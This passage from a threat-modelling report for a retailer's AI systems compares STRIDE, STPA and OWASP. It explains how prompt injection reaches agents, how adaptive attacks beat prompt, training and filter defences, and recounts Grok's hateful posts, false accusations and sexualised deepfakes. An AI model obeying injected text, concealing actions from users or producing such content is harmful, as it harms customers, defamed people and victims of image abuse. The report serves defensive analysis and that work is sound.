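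What STRIDE finds depends on how the team applies it. Schneider (2026), in *Threat modeling agentic AI*, shows how an assistant can pass a component-by-component STRIDE review and still be open to attack. The mailbox checks who can log in, the document search filters what it retrieves, and the tools have permission checks. His real example is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft Copilot that could be exploited without the victim clicking anything. The attack went from hostile input to leaked data through a series of legitimate steps, each working as designed. Schneider concludes that a team using STRIDE misses such an attack if it examines each component separately, but finds it if it examines the whole path.

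The retailer could make the same mistake, because its team can spot elevation of privilege only by examining the whole path from a public post to a payment.

Even when applied to the whole path, STRIDE doesn't help with failures that have no wrongdoer. The system may refuse a refund to a customer with a smashed parcel because the system prompt describes the damage policy too narrowly. It may also give money to a customer who only joked about the rainy summer and hasn't spoofed, tampered with or taken anything. No STRIDE category covers either case. A team could stretch "tampering" to include a manager's mistake in the system prompt, but it would have to think of the mistake first.

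### STPA and the refund call

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a safety engineering method that Nancy Leveson and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed for systems such as aircraft, in which accidents can happen even when every part works as specified. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend it for agents because many of their risks also arise from interactions between components.

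The analysis begins with losses, not attackers. The retailer would list money paid out wrongly, and also money it owes to customers and fails to pay. The team then draws who controls what. Staff control the refunds agent through its system prompt and permissions, and the agent controls the payment software through its calls. Information about the results should flow back up to both. For each control action, the team asks how it could be unsafe, in four forms:

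1. Nobody takes the action when it is needed. The agent refuses to refund a smashed parcel, or the ticket waits in the queue for a month.
2. Someone takes the action when it does harm. The agent refunds the customer who was joking.
3. The action comes too early, too late or in the wrong order. The agent pays before the customer has sent the coat back.
4. The action stops too soon or goes on too long. A manager extends the returns period in the system prompt for Christmas, and the extension is still there in March.

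The last form suits continuous actions, such as braking, better than one-off actions, such as a payment. It is still useful here because it applies to the staff's control over the agent, which a list of technical flaws would leave out.

Finally, the team asks why each unsafe action might happen. Suppose the payment company refunds €480 but its confirmation takes too long to arrive. The harness adds an error message to the model's input, the model outputs the same call again, and the customer receives €960 for a €480 order. Both payments are below the €500 limit, no attacker was involved, and repeating a failed call is usually reasonable. The refund was repeated because the error message didn't show whether the payment had failed or the confirmation was just late. The team can then require the payment software to reject a second refund for the same item, whatever the agent's call contains.

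STPA can also miss threats. Its diagram shows who is supposed to control what, so it leaves out a program with a stolen key, and the team may never ask about one. The team may also overlook the mention of the customer's health problem in the written reason unless it includes privacy among the losses. STPA-Sec, an extension for security, addresses deliberate interference, but the team still needs to know something about what attackers do, which it can learn from the catalogues.

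Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, told ReversingLabs that nobody can approve an agent's behaviour in advance, because the agent generates it afresh on every run. He would put the effort into detecting and correcting failures quickly rather than planning. That is a strong argument against trying to list every sequence of calls, but a much weaker one against STPA, because a team can say when a refund would be unsafe without predicting how the agent will come to issue it. Fast detection is also too late if the money has reached the customer's bank account and the retailer can't recover it.

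### How far to trust OWASP's ranking

Many operators will find the OWASP LLM list first, and may start at the top because its risks are numbered. Earlier editions ranked the risks by practitioners' votes alone. For 2026, the project also gathered 7,714 incident records from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms, and used classifiers to sort the 6,639 that had enough detail. The vote counted for three-quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one-quarter, so that one year of poor data could not override the judgement of hundreds of practitioners.

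These figures come from ReversingLabs, which spoke to the list's founder, Steve Wilson. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) and Respan give the same numbers. All three companies sell security or testing products. OWASP's September press release (2026) refers only to "thousands of real-world incidents".

The two sources of evidence differed most visibly on prompt injection, which practitioners voted first but which would have fallen out of the top ten on incident counts alone. OWASP kept it first. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports the project's reason, a "defense effect" in which teams fight injection so hard that few clean exploits reach a public database.

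The weights largely explain why prompt injection ranks first. Suppose each risk receives a vote score and an incident score between 0 and 1, weighted 0.75 and 0.25. A risk with the highest vote score and no incidents gets 0.75. A rival with the highest incident score could overtake it only with a vote score above two-thirds. Prompt injection's first place therefore mostly reflects what practitioners believe, and they may well be right, rather than the incident data.

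The defence effect is plausible, but the number of public records cannot confirm it. An attack enters the public record only if somebody tries it, it works, and somebody notices and reports it. If 1% of 10,000 attempted injections against well-defended systems succeed, and half of 200 attempts against undefended systems succeed, each group suffers 100 successful attacks. If victims notice a tenth of those attacks and report a fifth of the ones they notice, each group adds two records to the database, despite the difference in defences.

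The way incidents were classified could also have lowered the count of prompt injections. EchoLeak began with injected text and ended with leaked data, so a reviewer could reasonably file it under prompt injection or sensitive information disclosure. If the classifiers tended to label incidents by outcome, injection would look rarer than it is. That would support OWASP's ranking, but for a different reason than OWASP gives.

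Other remarks about the new edition are hard to reconcile with the explanation that low counts mean the defences are working. Invicti gives that explanation but also describes injection through images, audio and video as mostly undefended. Wilson told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their techniques faster than models are learning to detect them. Both points can be true if teams succeed by limiting what a fooled model can do, rather than by preventing it from being fooled. But then the low count reflects less damage and is weak evidence of how often injections succeed, which needs to be tested directly. A better test of the defences' effect would compare operators with strong and weak defences and count the attempts against each. If OWASP is right, the weakly defended operators should suffer many more successful attacks for the same number of attempts.

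By contrast, Respan reports that voters ranked misinformation low, though incident counts alone would have put it among the leading risks. It had the widest gap of any entry and finished seventh. Wrong answers may be easier to notice than injections, which would raise their count. Operators should still take the incident record seriously, because it shows that this failure often does harm in real use. Invicti suggests that voters still picture a person reading a wrong answer, when the answer may now trigger an action in other software.

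Incident records are good evidence that a kind of failure happens, and detailed ones show how. They don't give a failure rate for any particular system unless the number of conversations or tool calls is also known. The retailer should use the list to check for threats it has missed, and set its own priorities by testing and estimating its losses.

### What a small and a large team should use

A small team should begin with STPA's four forms, because they require little security knowledge and cover ordinary failures that attack lists miss. The retailer has five kinds of output that it cannot easily undo: published replies, chat answers, transcript e-mails, the refunds agent's e-mails, and refunds. Applying the four forms to each output gives 20 questions. Someone from customer service should take part, because they know which wrong promises cost the most.

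The team should then apply STRIDE to each whole path from an untrusted input to a refund or transcript e-mail, the two actions that most directly lose money or personal data. The retailer's map has five such paths, so STRIDE's six categories add 30 questions, bringing the total to 50. At eight minutes each, these take just under seven hours. The team can finish by checking both OWASP lists for anything it missed. Reading them earlier would steer the discussion towards attacks before anyone had raised problems such as a late refund. A team that rents its model and most of its software can skip MAESTRO and ATLAS.

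A large organisation with its own infrastructure, security staff and dozens of agents can justify more work. It should carry out a full STPA, with managers and suppliers on the control diagram, and have security engineers apply STRIDE at every trust boundary and along whole paths. Its testers and the people who write its alerts can use ATLAS as a guide. MAESTRO helps ensure that every layer has an owner, which is difficult once different departments run the data, the servers and the agents. The Five Eyes categories make reasonable headings for a shared register, particularly because they include accountability.

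Schneider suggests drawing the most dangerous paths as attack trees, which break an attacker's goal into the steps needed to reach it and show where a control could block them. An organisation that needs outside certification can also link each step to AIUC-1, an auditable standard for agents with about fifty requirements. In May 2026, OWASP published a mapping between AIUC-1 and its own agentic list, with the caveat that the mapping "identifies relevance, not sufficiency". The mapping also goes out of date quickly, and Schneider found that it still cites a requirement the standard has since retired.

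The main danger for a large team is that safety staff and security staff produce separate lists. The register should group threats by the action they lead to, regardless of the method used to find them. A refund that a thief obtains with a false ticket then appears next to a refund issued twice because confirmation was slow, and the team can see that a limit on total refunds per order would contain both.

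## Instructions hidden in what the system reads

All three of the retailer's systems read text that strangers wrote, and the model receives that text in the same input as the operator's instructions. Anyone who can write a public reply, a chat message or a delivery note can therefore try to instruct a model. An account that posts only from staff briefs avoids the problem as long as outsiders can't alter the briefs.

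*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) defines prompt injection as causing a model or application to treat content an attacker controls as instructions. People often confuse it with jailbreaking, in which a user talks a model into breaking its safety rules. The techniques overlap, and the damage depends on the tools the model can use. A jailbreak may produce offensive text in a chat without tools, but in an agent it can become a command to read, write or send something.

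### Why a model can't separate instructions from data

In a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C makes the case by comparison with SQL injection, a much older attack on databases. Programs query databases in a language called SQL. If a website pastes whatever a visitor types in a name box into a query, the visitor can type SQL and make the database run it. The standard fix is the parameterised query, in which the program sends the command and the name separately, so the database treats the name as a value whatever characters it contains.

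This repair works because a database handles commands and values differently. A model only predicts the next token from all the tokens before it, so the system prompt and a customer's complaint both influence the prediction. Training can strengthen the system prompt's influence, but nothing in the model guarantees that it will outweigh the complaint's.

David C lists three families of defence: detecting injection attempts, training models to prioritise instructions over anything in the data that resembles one, and marking which text is data. He argues that all three impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that doesn't have one, so he calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". A programmer could have fixed Hardy's compiler by making it check whether the user had the right to write to the billing file. A model has no comparable place to put that check, so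 some risk remains however good the defences are.

David C writes that prompt injection may never be totally mitigated. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) notes that OpenAI has called it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". SQL injection was known in the 1990s, but attacks peaked around 2010, by which time many websites depended on SQL and few had protected themselves. David C warns that a similar wave of breaches may follow if organisations build language models into most of their applications without planning for prompt injection.

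### Where the instructions get in

An injection can reach a model from the user, from retrieved content, from stored memory or from a tool's results, according to Hashemi Natanzi and Tang. Which of these sources matters most depends on the deployment.

Anyone who mentions a posting account supplies part of its input. Quoted posts and linked pages are also inputs if the account reads them. If the model accepts images, so is any writing in an attached picture, which a filter that checks only text will miss. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that work from screenshots, with injections placed in sidebars, advertisements and similar spots on the page. Across all the models, attacks succeeded less often on these agents (3.13%) than on agents using ordinary tools (4.82%), but for Gemini 2.5 Pro they succeeded more often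 with screenshots (16.2%) than with tools (8.9%). An operator therefore can't assume that a model good at ignoring hostile text is equally good at ignoring hostile pictures.

In customer chat, the attacker may be the customer, who can type instructions, see the reply and try again. The security company Cisco compared single-message attacks with attacks spread over several messages on 15 models. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* reports that the success rate rose from 3.6% to 16.2% against Claude Opus 4.6 with the longer attacks, and from 2.7% to 24.7% against GPT-5.4. Against Amazon's Nova Micro, it fell from 64.9% to 30.9%. Cisco tested the models without an operator's own safeguards, and many of its attacks were meant to elicit forbidden content rather than misuse tools, so the figures are a better guide to how models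 respond to pressure than to the risk that an attacker gets a system to issue a refund.

Chat systems also read material that the customer did not type into the chat. A photograph of a damaged parcel, a PDF receipt or a product review on a retrieved page can contain instructions. If the instructions are in a review, the customer is the victim, and the attacker may have posted the review months earlier.

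Hidden instructions have the most routes into an API-connected agent, because every tool that fetches something is a route. IT Brew's *In summary* (2025) describes how a researcher showed in July 2025 that text invisible to an e-mail's recipient could make Google's Gemini add a false security alert to its summary. Dziemian and colleagues put many of their injections in ordinary fields of a tool's results, such as "message" or "review". In one scenario, a marketing e-mail led an assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the user's summary. In the retailer's system, an injection could sit in the customer's delivery note in the order database.

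These routes are common in commercial products. Help Net Security's *Only 11% of production agents pass the AI agent security bar* (2026) reports on an assessment that found the lethal trifecta in 98 of 100 agents. Nearly all of the agents were exposed to indirect injection through documents, web pages, tickets and e-mails.

Stored memory lets an injection outlast the session it arrived in. Suppose a support chat saves a short note about each customer, and a hostile message makes it save an instruction. A later session reads the note as one of the company's own records, and nothing shows that the instruction came from a stranger. Deleting the original message does not delete the note, and an investigator who checks only the session where the damage happened will not find the attacker there. The retailer's tickets can carry an instruction forward in the same way.

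Researchers know less about this route than about the others. *Toward Secure LLM Agents* (Ling, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 247 papers and found that corrupted stored state was becoming a central concern, but that existing tests still under-represented long-running systems that keep state. Most of the success rates below come from a single session, so they don't measure what a saved instruction might do in later sessions.

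### The case that defences are working

A defence doesn't have to be perfect to be useful. Shops employ human clerks even though they sometimes fall for false complaints. If training and filters make successful injections rare enough, it may be reasonable for an operator to accept the remaining risk, even without a guarantee from the model's architecture.

The best published example is Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on the model as a browser agent succeeded 3.7% of the time without added protection, and in none of 129 scenarios with it. The protection, called Auto Mode, scans incoming material for hidden instructions before the model processes it and blocks dangerous actions before they run, so an attacker has to get past both layers. The result is impressive, but if the scenarios are a fair sample, it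 is still compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%, by the usual 95% calculation.

Improvement is also visible outside Anthropic. The security company Gray Swan runs public contests in which people attack models, and its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* uses attacks from those contests. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, these attacks compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon within 15 attempts 2.3% of the time, compared with 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run. An operator that chooses a model on price alone could lose most of the past two years' progress in resisting attacks.

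David C accepts that training the model and marking data make attacks harder, so the two positions differ in what they predict about determined attackers. If the NCSC argument is right, more capable attackers with more attempts should keep finding injections that work, whereas if the defences have caught up, the success rate should level off near zero and stay there even against better attackers.

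To decide between them, an independent team would need to attack a complete product, including its filters, with knowledge of its defences, a large budget and the freedom to adapt. If the attack success rate stayed close to zero through several rounds, the NCSC's warning would matter much less in practice. That result would not refute the argument about mechanism, because one team's failure to break a defence does not prove that nobody can. Only a model that enforced a boundary between instructions and data would refute it.

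### What happened when attackers could adapt

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), now a year old, is the closest thing to that test on a broad set of defences. The researchers took 12 published defences, most of which had reported near-zero success rates for attackers, and attacked each one again. The original evaluations had mostly used static attacks, which are texts written before the defence existed. In the new, adaptive attacks, a program proposed candidate texts, scored each one against the defence, revised the best, and repeated the cycle. The researchers set no fixed limit on attempts and assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power.

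Most of the defences fell more than 90% of the time. What counted as success followed each defence's own benchmark, which for agents usually meant that the model carried out the attacker's task with its tools. Three kinds of defence matter most to an operator:

- Instructions in the prompt. One defence marked off trusted text, and another repeated the user's request after the untrusted material. Static attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, and adaptive ones more than 95%.
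- Training. MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, went from 2% under static attacks to 96%.
- Filters. Separate detectors read the material and flagged anything suspicious. Adaptive attacks beat three of the four more than 90% of the time, and the fourth, PIGuard, 71% of the time.

The filters failed partly because many successful injections looked like ordinary business text. A real company might send a notice that its policy requires some step, so a filter strict enough to catch such a notice will also block genuine messages. David C makes the related point that an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways to get past filters that block known phrases.

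The MELON defence runs the model twice, replacing the user's request in the second run with one to summarise the tool results. If both runs make the same tool calls, those calls probably came from an injection. Attackers got past MELON 76% of the time when they didn't know how it worked and 95% of the time when they did.

Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest with more than 500 participants, who together broke every scenario in a selected set, while the automated search broke 69%. The conditions favoured the attackers. For instance, the search program had access to a filter's confidence score, which a stranger writing to the retailer would not have. Most of the defences were also research prototypes on models that developers have since replaced. The result is strong evidence against trusting a low attack success rate on static tests, but weaker evidence about current products. A later study,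 *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), found the same gap with a small open model, where defences that did well on static tests let through up to 50.0% of adaptive attacks.

### The 2026 measurements

Dziemian and colleagues published the largest recent public test of indirect injection, a contest that Gray Swan ran with the UK AI Security Institute, its American counterpart CAISI and several developers. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded at least once against each model. They saw the conversation leading up to the injection, knew which action they had to cause, and could revise their text after seeing the model's response. In most scenarios, an attempt succeeded only if the agent took the harmful action and its final message gave the user no sign of it.

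The other measurements come from four tests, including Gray Swan's hazard tracker. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses* cites Anthropic's results for Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, on programming tasks. The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) gives Anthropic's figures for Opus 5 on a Gray Swan benchmark of 1,130 collected attacks in 28 scenarios. The newest and most demanding test comes from Google DeepMind. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) ran 16 attacking agents in eight teams. The agents shared notes and a leaderboard of their best attempts, and could together make up to 320 attempts on each of 100 scenarios.

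| Test | Model attacked | Attempts | Could the attacker adapt? | What counted as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public contest | Claude Opus 4.5 | 1 (average) | Yes | Harmful action, usually also hidden from the user | 0.5% |
| Public contest | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 (average) | Yes | The same | 8.5% |
| Shade | Claude Opus 4.5 | 1, 10, 100 | Yes | Attack succeeded in a programming task | 4.7%, 33.6%, 63.0% |
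| Gray Swan benchmark | Claude Opus 5 | 1, 15 | No, collected attacks | Agent hijacked by injected text | 0.2%, 2.0% |
| Hazard tracker | Gemini 4 Argon | 15 | No, collected attacks | Agent compromised | 2.3% |
| Agent swarm | Gemini 4 Argon | 150, 320 | Yes | Exact call to an unrelated tool | 13%, 34% |

Gemini 4 Argon's results depended heavily on the test. Collected attacks compromised the model 2.3% of the time, while the swarm eventually broke a third of its scenarios. Part of the difference comes from the goal of the attacks. Kurakin and colleagues asked for harmless calls, such as logging someone's blood pressure during a task about tutoring, because a model may refuse a plainly harmful request without noticing that it came from the wrong person. A refund is much more like a harmless call than an obvious crime, so their choice suits the retailer well.

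The swarm test also has limits, because its attackers received a score after every attempt and Google switched off the defences outside the model. A smaller experiment attacked the older Gemini 3.6 Flash as Google sells it, with those defences on, and broke 6 of 80 scenarios within 25 attempts. That rate is much lower, but the attacker was weaker, its budget smaller and its goals different, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the defences. Settling that would take a test of the strongest attacker against the complete product, which is still missing.

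The swarm results give some support to both sides. Under the same attack, Gemini 3.6 Flash resisted only 1% of scenarios and Gemini 4 Argon resisted 66%, which is real progress within one developer's models. But the result depended heavily on the attacker. When Kurakin and colleagues used weaker models to attack, Argon still resisted about 97% to 100% of scenarios after 150 attempts. When another copy of Argon led the attack, Argon resisted 87%. On this evidence, a defence's score can fall simply because attackers have obtained a better model, which fits the NCSC argument better.

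Figures from different developers are rarely comparable because each company tests in its own way, as VentureBeat found when it compared four companies' safety documents. Results also depend on how success is judged. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark that includes several older models, a language model judged 19.6% of attacks successful on average, while a set of fixed checks counted only 15.4%. In *ENT-IPI Bench* (2026), Cohen and Segal, who work for a company that sells AI safety services, report that eight leading models each failed most of 147 workplace scenarios. Their result still illustrates that a model can do well on one collection of scenarios and badly on another.

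The contest's figures also understate the risk for unsupervised systems, because Dziemian and colleagues usually counted an attack only if the agent's final message concealed it. If nobody reads that message, the harmful action is a failure whether or not the agent conceals it. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, nearly twice its headline rate, and the more robust models did so in 1% to 3%.

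### One attempt and many

The success rate for a single attempt measures the risk from an attacker who tries only once. A real attacker can keep trying until one attempt works, so the chance of success grows with the number of attempts, even if the attempts themselves don't improve. In the public contest, Claude Opus 4.5 resisted 99.5% of attempts, but participants still broke it on 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted.

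Attackers can also learn from earlier attempts. Kurakin and colleagues tested attacking agents that could save successful strategies and reuse them on later scenarios. Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted attacks in 35% of scenarios when the agents started with no strategies and could not save any, but in 5% when they could. An operator whose system is attacked after many others therefore faces a better attacker than the first target did.

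Some scenarios stay hard for a particular model however often someone tries, which limits how much repeated attempts raise the success rate. Shade's 63.0% success rate after a hundred attempts is well below what a hundred independent tries at 4.7% each would produce. An operator therefore can't reliably work out a long-run rate from a single-attempt rate, and should ask for both.

Limiting how many messages each visitor can send helps less than it seems to, because an attacker can rent the same model or a similar one, practise on it in private, and send the retailer only the attack that worked. In Dziemian and colleagues' benchmark, the 44 attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded against the other models 44% to 81% of the time. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* notes that attacks transferred easily from robust models to weaker ones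 but not in the other direction. An operator with a weak model may therefore face attacks developed against a strong one.

The retailer's systems also differ in how much feedback they give an attacker. The chat replies within seconds. The posting account replies in public, so anyone watching can see whether an attempt worked. The refunds agent reveals less, because the attacker may have to wait for an e-mail or a payment. Each failed attempt also leaves a ticket that staff could notice.

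### What to write in the threat model

The analyst should assume that the model may follow any instruction that reaches it, and record what would happen if it did. David C applies the same rule to tools, saying the analyst should picture the worst that could happen if the attacker had direct access to the tools. Measured attack success rates help an operator choose between models and decide which threats to address first. They don't justify leaving a route out of the threat model, because the rate depends on the attacker, and the operator doesn't know who that will be.

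For the delivery note, the retailer's entry might read:

| Question | Entry |
|---|---|
| Who can write it? | Any customer, at checkout |
| What reads it? | The website chat and the refunds agent |
| What if the chat follows an instruction in it? | A false answer, a transcript sent to any e-mail address, or a ticket for the refunds agent |
| What if the refunds agent does? | E-mails to anyone, and refunds of up to €500 each, with no limit on their number |
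| What would hold regardless? | The €500 limit on each refund |
| What has testing shown? | Model version, number of attempts, whether the tester could adapt, and date |

The entry contains no attack wording, so it stays valid when someone invents a new technique. The analyst must revise it when the retailer adds a tool, changes a permission or lets another system read the note. The entry also covers a customer who means no harm and writes "please refund the postage if this arrives late". If the agent treats that sentence as an instruction, the retailer pays a refund that its policy may not allow.

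## Social media accounts that post by themselves

The posting account has the fewest permissions of the retailer's three systems, but its mistakes can hurt people who have never dealt with the shop.

### The posting loop

An account that answers replies repeats the same six steps:

1. Trigger: someone mentions the account.
2. Context: the harness collects the post, the thread above it and any quoted posts or pictures.
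3. Generation: the model drafts a reply.
4. Checks: filters inspect the draft.
5. Publication: the platform shows the reply under the operator's name.
6. Spread: people copy, repost and answer the reply, and some of their answers trigger the account again.

The first two steps let strangers control the topic and most of the material. Anyone can ask for the shop's opinion on an election, without using a hidden instruction. After six jokes about a politician, a likely continuation is a seventh, posted under the shop's name.

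When it generates a reply, the account may repeat or endorse a false claim from the thread. Filters can miss an endorsement of an offensive post because the offensive words are in the post, not the reply. For example, if a stranger insults an ethnic group and asks whether the shop agrees, a hate-speech filter that checks only the reply would not flag "Absolutely, and thanks for asking!" A useful filter has to check the reply together with the post it answers. To catch a wrong price, it also needs access to the correct prices.

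A published reply also sits on a platform the operator doesn't control. If the platform allows editing, the stranger who asked the question can change it so that a harmless "yes" answers something else. If the operator deletes the reply without saving it and its thread, it loses the evidence it needs to find out why the system posted it, though critics will still have any screenshots they took.

As a reply spreads, it can also start a loop with another automated account. Suppose a delivery company's account answers every mention automatically, and it and the retailer's account begin thanking each other. If each takes a minute to respond, the retailer's account will publish 720 replies a day in that thread, compared with its usual total of 300. Nothing in the conversation would cause either program to stop. A limit on replies per thread would end the exchange, whatever the models generate.

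In 2016, Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay on Twitter and learned how much strangers can influence such an account. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) recounts that users baited Tay into racist and antisemitic statements in less than 24 hours, and that Microsoft took it down and apologised. Tay is now mainly of historical interest because the technology has changed so much, but modern posting accounts have the same position in public conversations, and their best-documented failures also involve Hitler.

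### Grok in May 2025: a change to the prompt

Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company xAI, has an account on X (formerly Twitter) that replies in public when users mention it. According to the xAI statement that VentureBeat reprinted, someone changed the account's prompt without authorisation at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic.

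For several hours, people who asked Grok about unrelated subjects received replies about "white genocide" in South Africa, a claim that courts, journalists and human rights groups have widely disputed. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* cites a question about a baseball player's salary that led to a discussion of the killing of white farmers. The failure was easy to notice because the replies were public and plainly off the subject, and users and journalists shared screenshots. Many of the replies were later deleted.

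xAI published its explanation late the next day. It said that whoever made the change had circumvented the existing review process, and it promised three measures:

- It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, where anyone could examine each change.
- It would add checks so that employees could not alter the prompt without review.
- It would set up a round-the-clock team to respond to bad answers that automated systems missed.

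The statement did not identify the person responsible or explain how the change got past review. VentureBeat could not establish whether it was a political stunt, an act by a disgruntled employee or an experiment that went wrong. The incident was the second of its kind that year. Platformer reports that in February a prompt update briefly stopped Grok from naming Musk or Donald Trump as prominent spreaders of misinformation. xAI reversed that change and blamed it on an employee who had come from OpenAI.

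xAI's explanation is incomplete even if it was right about both employees. One person was able to change what the account said to everyone, and three months later somebody still could. Whatever the person's motive, an operator can stop anyone from doing this alone by making the software that releases the prompt require a second person's approval, with no exception for senior managers, who may be the most able to talk a colleague out of following a procedure.

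The account also posted an explanation that blamed a "rogue employee". That explanation was no better as evidence than any other generated text, and Platformer warned readers not to trust a chatbot's explanation of itself. The retailer should stop its account from answering questions about its own failures, because reporters are likely to ask and could reasonably quote an invented answer as the company's position.

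### Grok in July 2025: a change to the code

The next failure came less than eight weeks later. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes a statement in which xAI said that it updated code upstream of the account at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July. The update unexpectedly added retired instructions to the model's input. It stayed live for 16 hours, during which the account praised Hitler, published antisemitic replies and called itself "MechaHitler", after a video-game character.

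The posts quickly drew attention, including from far-right figures who welcomed them. xAI said it noticed the problem on the morning of 8 July and began investigating. Sixteen hours after the update would be about 3 p.m., so if "morning" means before noon, the account kept posting for at least three hours after the company noticed the problem.

To find the cause, xAI ran ablations, tests that remove one part of a system at a time to see what changes. It blamed three instructions, which told Grok to be blunt and not worry about offending people, to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and "keep it engaging". Together, according to xAI, they made Grok more likely to continue whatever was already in a thread, including hate speech.

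Two of those instructions could appear in any shop's brand guidelines. Matching a customer's tone is good advice when she is asking about a coat, but it is dangerous when a stranger is trying to provoke the account, and the same instruction applies in both cases. The retailer should therefore test every change to its system prompt on hostile threads as well as ordinary questions.

xAI said it had removed the retired code, reorganised the whole system to prevent further abuse and would publish the new prompt. It had already announced, on the evening of 8 July, that it had taken action to ban hate speech before Grok posts. That suggests the check between generation and publication had been missing or too weak.

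This may not be the full story. NPR traced the behaviour to a different instruction, added the previous weekend, to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" if they were well substantiated. xAI deleted that instruction on 8 July, but it was not among the three that the company later blamed. Musk said that Grok had been too compliant with users. That fits the replies that people goaded out of it, but not the ones that Engadget says appeared without prompting.

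Solomon Messing, a research professor at New York University who used to work at Twitter, doubted that any single prompt instruction could explain so much of Grok's behaviour. In Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'*, he said that a change in training was more likely. xAI's fuller account, published later, partly resolves his doubt, because three instructions combined with a thread full of extremist posts would influence a model more than one instruction alone. But xAI gave no figures for how much each instruction had changed the replies, so outsiders can't judge how much of the behaviour the instructions explain.

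The measures xAI had promised in May mostly guarded against employees editing the prompt. If xAI's July account is right, the bad instructions came from code that assembles the model's input, so reviewing the prompt file would not have caught them. After each release, the retailer should save the complete input that the model receives and have software compare its fixed parts with the version that staff approved. This would reveal any extra instruction, whether it came from an employee, a supplier or forgotten code.

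The promise of round-the-clock monitoring didn't prevent a 16-hour failure either. At its usual rate, the retailer's account would publish about 200 replies in that time.

An account that posts by itself can harm a specific person. During the July episode, Grok posted that a woman in a screenshot had celebrated the deaths of children in the Texas floods, and tagged an X account as hers. NPR found what appeared to be the same video on TikTok from 2021, four years before the floods, and the owner of the tagged account appeared to have no connection with the woman. The tagged account has since disappeared from X. A false accusation like this can be defamatory, and deleting it doesn't stop people who have already read it and started looking for the person it identifies.

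### Sexualised images of real people

The most serious Grok case arose from a feature that the company chose to release. An AFP report carried by Antena 3's *UE interzice aplicațiile care „dezbracă” oameni* says that an image-editing button appeared just before Christmas 2025 and let users alter any picture on the platform. People used it to remove the clothes of women and children in real photographs. Users could also request such edits in a public reply, and Grok's account would post the result for everyone to see.

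The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok generated and posted about 3 million sexualised images on X between 29 December 2025 and 8 January 2026, or roughly three every second. According to FOX 5 DC's *Virginia sues SpaceX, X and xAI over explicit, child exploitation deepfakes* (2026), the estimate included about 23,000 images depicting children, and nearly 30% of the flagged images of children were still public a week or more later. Libnanews' *Grok* (2026) notes that these figures are estimates, not a count of victims. Even if they were ten times too high, the operator could not have reviewed the images one by one after publication.

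In early January, X limited image editing on the platform to paying subscribers, while the separate Grok app and website stayed free. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Sued Over Alleged Grok Profits* (2026) reports that in mid-January xAI said it had blocked pictures of people in revealing clothing where such pictures were illegal. The next month, Reuters found that Grok still produced sexualised images even when users said the people in them had not consented. Virginia investigators reported a similar failure shortly before the state sued in November. They also said that when Grok blocked a request, it sometimes explained which words had triggered the filter.

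Filtering requests by their wording is a poor defence here because the wording doesn't show whether the person in the photograph agreed to the edit. An ordinary operator is safer not connecting an image editor to a public account. The retailer would lose very little, since its customers don't need edited photographs to track their parcels.

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, very large platforms must assess the risks their services create. Vergnolle (2026) found in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* that none of X's three annual reports mentioned Grok as a potential risk, although X had built it into the platform. One of the reports classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". A threat model should at least have listed Grok, which was about to fail.

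Virginia goes further and alleges that the weak safeguards were deliberate. The state says in its complaint, quoted in The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot’s generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026), that the companies removed standard protections to attract users and promoted a "spicy mode" designed to produce nudity. SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026 and renamed its AI division SpaceX Super Intelligence in October. The division says it tightened protections promptly when it learned of the misuse. If Virginia is right, better testing alone would not have prevented the harm, because the managers who would have received the results wanted the feature.

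By early December 2026, none of the main official cases over the images had reached a final decision:

- United Kingdom: the media regulator Ofcom opened its case on 12 January. In Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), last updated on 14 October, it narrowed the investigation to X's duties on illegal content and had not yet issued a provisional finding. It can fine a company £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Ofcom also said that gaps in the law prevented it from investigating images created in the separate Grok service.
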